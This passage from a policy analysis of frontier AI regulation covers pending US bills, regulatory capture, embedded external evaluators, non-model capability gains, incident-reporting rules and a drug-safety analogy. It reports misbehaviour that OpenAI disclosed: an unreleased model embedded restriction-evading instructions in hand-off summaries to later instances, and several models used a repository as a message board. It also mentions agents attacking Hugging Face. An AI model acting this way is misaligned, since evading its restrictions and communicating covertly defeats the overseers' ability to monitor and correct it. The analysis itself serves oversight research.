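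MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model. This kind of licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator with doubts can wait, which helps when a test turns up something strange that nobody yet understands. But this advantage depends on the conditions for approval. If the law requires the regulator to approve any model that passes a set of named tests, the regulator can't withhold approval over a problem those tests don't cover.

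SAFE AI comes closest to covering an advance nobody aimed at. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. An evaluator working inside Anthropic in February could have pressed for more than a 24-hour review. The government could change the standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability does not depend on a list of abilities, so it gives developers a financial reason to look for ones no official has named.

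A broad power is still of little use to officials who don't know about the danger. It could also be challenged in court. A company told that its model was "unacceptably dangerous" for a reason found in no standard would probably sue, and a court might want a clearer rule than that the danger was unexpected. As a compromise, officials could be allowed to delay a release for a short, fixed period because of an unlisted danger, after which they would have to publish a standard or let the release proceed.

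None of the bills is close to becoming law. The July version of FRONTIER went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which may help all three bills, since each has a Democratic sponsor.

### Cost, delay and capture

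Broader testing takes more work, partly because it raises more false alarms. Suppose a regulator requires tests for 40 dangers, and each test wrongly flags a safe model 2 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent, so more than half of safe models would face further investigation. The regulator could make each test harder to trigger, but the tests would then detect fewer real dangers.

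This is a good reason for a flag to lead to a second look instead of an automatic ban. It is a weaker reason not to test, because there are few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. It also warns that a test requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An understaffed agency would either delay every release or approve models it had barely examined.

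Delaying a release can also do harm. Software maintainers could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, so withholding it from them would have left those flaws unfixed. Releasing a model only to organisations that maintain important software avoids much of this harm. This works less well when the model's benefits depend on wide use or when a rival is about to release something similar.

The law can also be slow. Most of SAFE AI's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps growing about tenfold a year, it will be about 32 times greater by then, and tests written on the day the bill passed would be badly out of date. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours private verifiers, saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing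 them in place won't work". Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed in law. They are right about the tests, but their argument applies just as well to FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk, which would also be fixed in law.

Regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant for them, is harder to answer. Companies know the most about their own models, and the few people qualified to test the models often want to work for those companies or depend on them for access. A demanding licence may also shut out smaller competitors.

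Anthropic's proposal shows how capture might work. The company circulated a confidential draft bill that would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

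Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would have denied the government the freedom that Anthropic used when it withheld Mythos Preview for a reason outside its own policy.

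The usual response is to make the testers independent of the companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits. The July version of FRONTIER would require verifiers to disclose their funding, and Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. SAFE AI would use government evaluators, who do not depend on developers for business, although they may hope to work for one later.

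Using independent auditors does more to ensure accurate results than to ensure the right choice of tests. An honest auditor who checks a model for three named dangers will report accurately, but only on those three. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore gains more by keeping the list of dangers short than by corrupting the auditor. Legislators could make it harder to keep the list short by letting outside researchers, as well as developers and officials, propose new tests, and by requiring the regulator to explain publicly why it rejects a proposal.

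## Catching advances inside the developer and after release

A test before release covers one version of a model, with the prompts and tools testers know about at the time. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it, so a test at that point would have come too late to prevent harm from internal use. People discover other abilities much later, as they did with GPT-3's response to chain-of-thought prompting.

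OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an incident that became public in summer 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on how a company runs its models, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo was preparing to work inside AI companies, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing holds whoever does the testing.

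### Gains that do not come from the model

People can also make a model more capable without retraining it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains" in *Position* and describe three main sources. Nine of the 11 researchers work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Using more computation when a model runs can improve its performance, an effect called inference gain. When researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, generate many candidate solutions and repeatedly combine them, it performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Restricting access to the strongest models is less useful if people can make up part of the difference by running a weaker one for longer.

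Systems gains come from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Such systems are cheap to build compared with pre-training, and anyone who learns how one works can copy it.

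Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified weapons research or a government's secret list of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by a thousand would. But they have no measurements of the gain from classified assets, and the few people who could measure it are unlikely to publish the results.

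Someone who builds an attack system using a model intends the ability it provides, but the model's developer did not plan it, and it may go undetected for as long as the builder keeps quiet. Asking the developer about its goals would not reveal the ability, and the developer's own tests would help only if it had tried something similar.

To make such tests more realistic, Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of trying to find the model's absolute limit. Developers would also watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new techniques and retest old models when one appeared. This would have worked well for chain-of-thought prompting after Wei's team published it, since OpenAI could have rerun its tests within days, but it would not have helped in the 20 months before publication.

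Goemans and colleagues also propose remedies that involve companies other than the developer. A firm that builds a much more capable system on another developer's model would test that system itself. Cloud companies could look for unusual computing patterns and might examine selected logs if a customer's activity also set off an automated content filter. The researchers concede that the privacy and commercial obstacles are serious, and that misuse may not need enough computation to stand out.

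One of the two objections they consider is that the underlying model still limits what any system can do, and that striking demonstrations such as Big Sleep used models at or near the frontier. They reply that even if the frontier stays where it is, cheaper methods let more people reach dangerous abilities. This is a good reply, but it concerns how abilities spread more than how they first appear. The jump in exploit writing between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, for example, came from a new model.

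The other objection is that the proposed alternatives are premature and would create an inefficient patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues answer that waiting until model-level rules have failed would leave everyone unprepared. Google DeepMind could benefit if some duties moved to cloud companies and to firms that build on its models, but the proposals keep developers' existing duties and add company-wide ones.

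### Checks during training

Developers can first notice a new ability during training, by testing saved copies of the model called checkpoints. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and an ability is equally likely to appear on any of them. With a single test at the end, the ability goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. Testing a checkpoint every 15 days cuts the average to 7.5 days, as long as the tests cover the ability and detect it.

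Checkpoints are harder to test than finished models. One saved during pre-training may not follow instructions reliably, so it can fail a task it could do after a little fine-tuning. Testing more often also doesn't widen the range of abilities tested, so it is most useful for dangers a developer already knows to look for.

Only the developer's staff normally see these results, and only the developer can pause the run or keep the model away from its other employees. Outsiders have begun to get similar access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning the models wrote before answering. METR assessed all four companies over the same month, whether or not they were about to release anything.

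### Outside assessors with inside access

Anthropic went further, announcing on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety.

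This arrangement suits unplanned advances because an assessor who hears about an odd result can investigate it without having planned to test for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these assessors can watch models "take shape in training" and identify blind spots, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

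Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff began work on 12 August, and that METR published on 5 November, 12 weeks later.

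A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December to provide the full report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Both concerns are reasonable, and a government body with the right security clearance could perhaps read the full version without publishing it.

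Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The examiners' agency can order a bank to change what it does. METR can warn Anthropic and, after redaction, the public, but it cannot stop a training run.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own subject.

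| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only that run |
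| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by examining the network's internal workings | Model internals | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they do not meet that promise, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the same of its own access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*,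 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The new terms still improve on the old ones. A year earlier, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved outside testers' publications, and its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Now OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so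 people with authority over the company will see findings that the public cannot.

The choice of subjects is a bigger limitation for catching unplanned advances. All four assessments concentrate on alignment, monitoring or the workings of training, and none is a general search for new abilities. METR's brief is the most open-ended, because it includes failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and METR sets its own priorities within the run. An assessor looking for deception would find an unexpected skill in biology only by luck.

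### Employees who raise concerns

Employees see more than any visitor and usually see it sooner. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers reports of AI Act breaches.

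California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer on another team who discovers a new ability by chance may have to rely on more general employment law. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Someone who has seen a model do something strange but does not yet know whether it is dangerous may not meet that standard.

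A better channel for early doubts would let any employee raise them without alleging wrongdoing, and would require someone to investigate. The attorney general can act on evidence that a company broke the law, but has little to act on if the company just didn't notice something. In most such cases, the quickest remedy is probably for the company to run another test.

### Incident reports required by law

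Once something has gone wrong, developers have deadlines for telling the authorities.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office | 72 hours |
| The code of practice for the EU AI Act | The European AI Office | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |

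The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no specific deadline. The voluntary code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

These reporting duties mostly apply once harm has occurred. California's list includes injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. One item covers cases without injury, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that discovered its model had a new skill at writing exploits, but saw no sign of misuse, would apparently have no incident to report.

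Officials' powers to act on a report also vary. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that fails to report, but the law doesn't let the emergency office take a model off the market. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither power helps much when an ability has not yet hurt anyone and nobody has reported it.

Legislators could close part of this gap by requiring developers to report dangerous abilities they did not expect, even if no harm has followed. Federally funded American biologists already have a similar duty when an experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result.

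### Publishing behaviour before anyone can explain it

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of misaligned behaviour soon after observing it, whether or not the company had explained or fixed the cause. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six reports, which covered the previous six months. In one, an unreleased model summarised its work so that a later instance could continue. In 27 of these summaries it included instructions that resembled attempts to get round its own restrictions, although it had no obvious reward for doing so.

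In another case, several models used an internal software repository as a message board. OpenAI warned that such communication can "unintentionally enhance capabilities". Such reports help capability evaluators, because a test of one model working alone would underestimate what several could do by sharing answers.

Anybody can read the reports, and other developers can search their own records for the same behaviour. A full explanation could take months, and a rival might train a model with the same fault in the meantime. But OpenAI decides what to publish, and nobody outside the company has to act on it. The framework is also for misalignment. If a model obediently carried out a task that nobody thought it could do, the capability would be unexpected but would not count as misalignment.

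Pearl also reports that some security experts think basic controls could have prevented OpenAI's recent incidents. Early publication helps other people prepare, but it doesn't justify weak controls.

### How drug regulators find unexpected effects

Medicine has a much older system for finding side effects that trials missed. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors, patients and drug companies for as long as a drug is on sale. In the United States, a company must report a serious reaction within 15 days if it is unexpected, meaning that the drug's label does not list it.

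Many of these reports describe coincidences. To find the ones worth investigating, analysts check whether an effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other effects |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the odds of liver injury among reports for the new drug by the odds among reports for all the others:

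ROR = (40 / 960) / (2,000 / 198,000) ≈ 4.1.

The 95 per cent confidence interval is

e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/2,000 + 1/198,000)),

or about 3.0 to 5.7. Analysts commonly treat a result as a signal if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least a few cases. This one would qualify. It does not mean that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely, because nobody knows from these reports how many people took it without trouble. Publicity about a drug can also prompt more reports.

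A computer can repeat the calculation for every combination of drug and recorded effect, so nobody has to suspect a link beforehand. This is the system's main advantage over a list of tests, although an effect still needs a suitable category in the database.

Most adverse effects are never reported to the database. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. At that rate, the 40 reports in the example would represent roughly 670 cases. The odds ratio would stay the same if people under-reported liver injury and other effects equally, because the missing reports would cancel out. But the signal would take longer to appear, and a rare effect might never produce enough reports for a signal.

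After a signal, medical reviewers examine the individual cases. The FDA can then require a new warning or a further study, restrict who may supply the drug, or withdraw its approval. Reports alone are weak evidence when the effect is already common. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and many of the people taking it were old enough to be at risk of heart attacks anyway. Merck, its maker, withdrew it in 2004 after a controlled trial of whether it prevented growths in the bowel showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

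### What transfers to AI, and what does not

The definition of "unexpected" in American drug regulation would be useful in AI law. A drug company must report a serious reaction that is missing from the drug's label. Similarly, the law could require a developer to report any serious ability that is missing from the report it published with the model. Officials would still have to define "serious", but they would not need to foresee every ability.

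A company that runs a model on its own computers also has better data than a drug regulator. It can count all conversations as well as those that caused concern, so it can calculate rates directly and compare a new model with an old one. Privacy promises limit this, because the company can't inspect some customers' conversations. A company that releases a model's weights has no such records when other people run the model themselves.

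The incentives to report differ between medicine and AI. A patient with liver injury wants help and has no reason to hide it. Someone who discovers that a model can break into banks may be delighted, and the victims may not know that a model was involved. AI monitoring that relied on voluntary reports could easily miss more than 94 per cent of the most dangerous uses.

Some models are also much harder to recall than drugs. Pharmacies can return unsold pills, and patients eventually run out of the ones they have. A developer can shut off a hosted model within minutes, which is faster than any drug recall. But if the developer has published the weights, people can keep and copy them indefinitely, so an order to withdraw the model would stop only the official distribution. Regulators therefore have to do most of their checking of open models before the weights are released.

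Some harm would also happen before enough cases had been reported to produce a signal. Mythos Preview could write a working exploit overnight, and an attacker could use one against thousands of computers well before a 15-day reporting deadline. Counting cases works for harms that affect people one at a time, but not when a single event would be a catastrophe.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer that cannot take back an ability can still choose who gets it first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. This gave defenders some benefit from an ability that Anthropic had not set out to create.

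Fixing flaws can take much longer than finding them. In April, over 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Some delay was inevitable so early in the project, but a backlog can also grow.

A maintainer has to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Users then have to install it. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. If a model produced 1,000 valid reports a month and maintainers could fix 300, they would have a backlog of 4,200 after six months. False alarms would take up more of their time. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts users who are slow to update at greater risk.

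Staged access is still reasonable despite these problems, because the flaws existed before the model found them and attackers might have discovered some anyway. But the problems suggest that the length of the head start should depend on how many important flaws people have fixed, and that developers should pay for repairs as well as searches. A single company cannot guarantee the extra time, because the head start ends when a rival releases a similar model.

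Staged access also requires somebody to have noticed the ability, but other defences do not. Goemans and colleagues point to an American requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. These suppliers can refuse a dangerous order whether the design came from a textbook or from a model whose developer did not know it could produce one.
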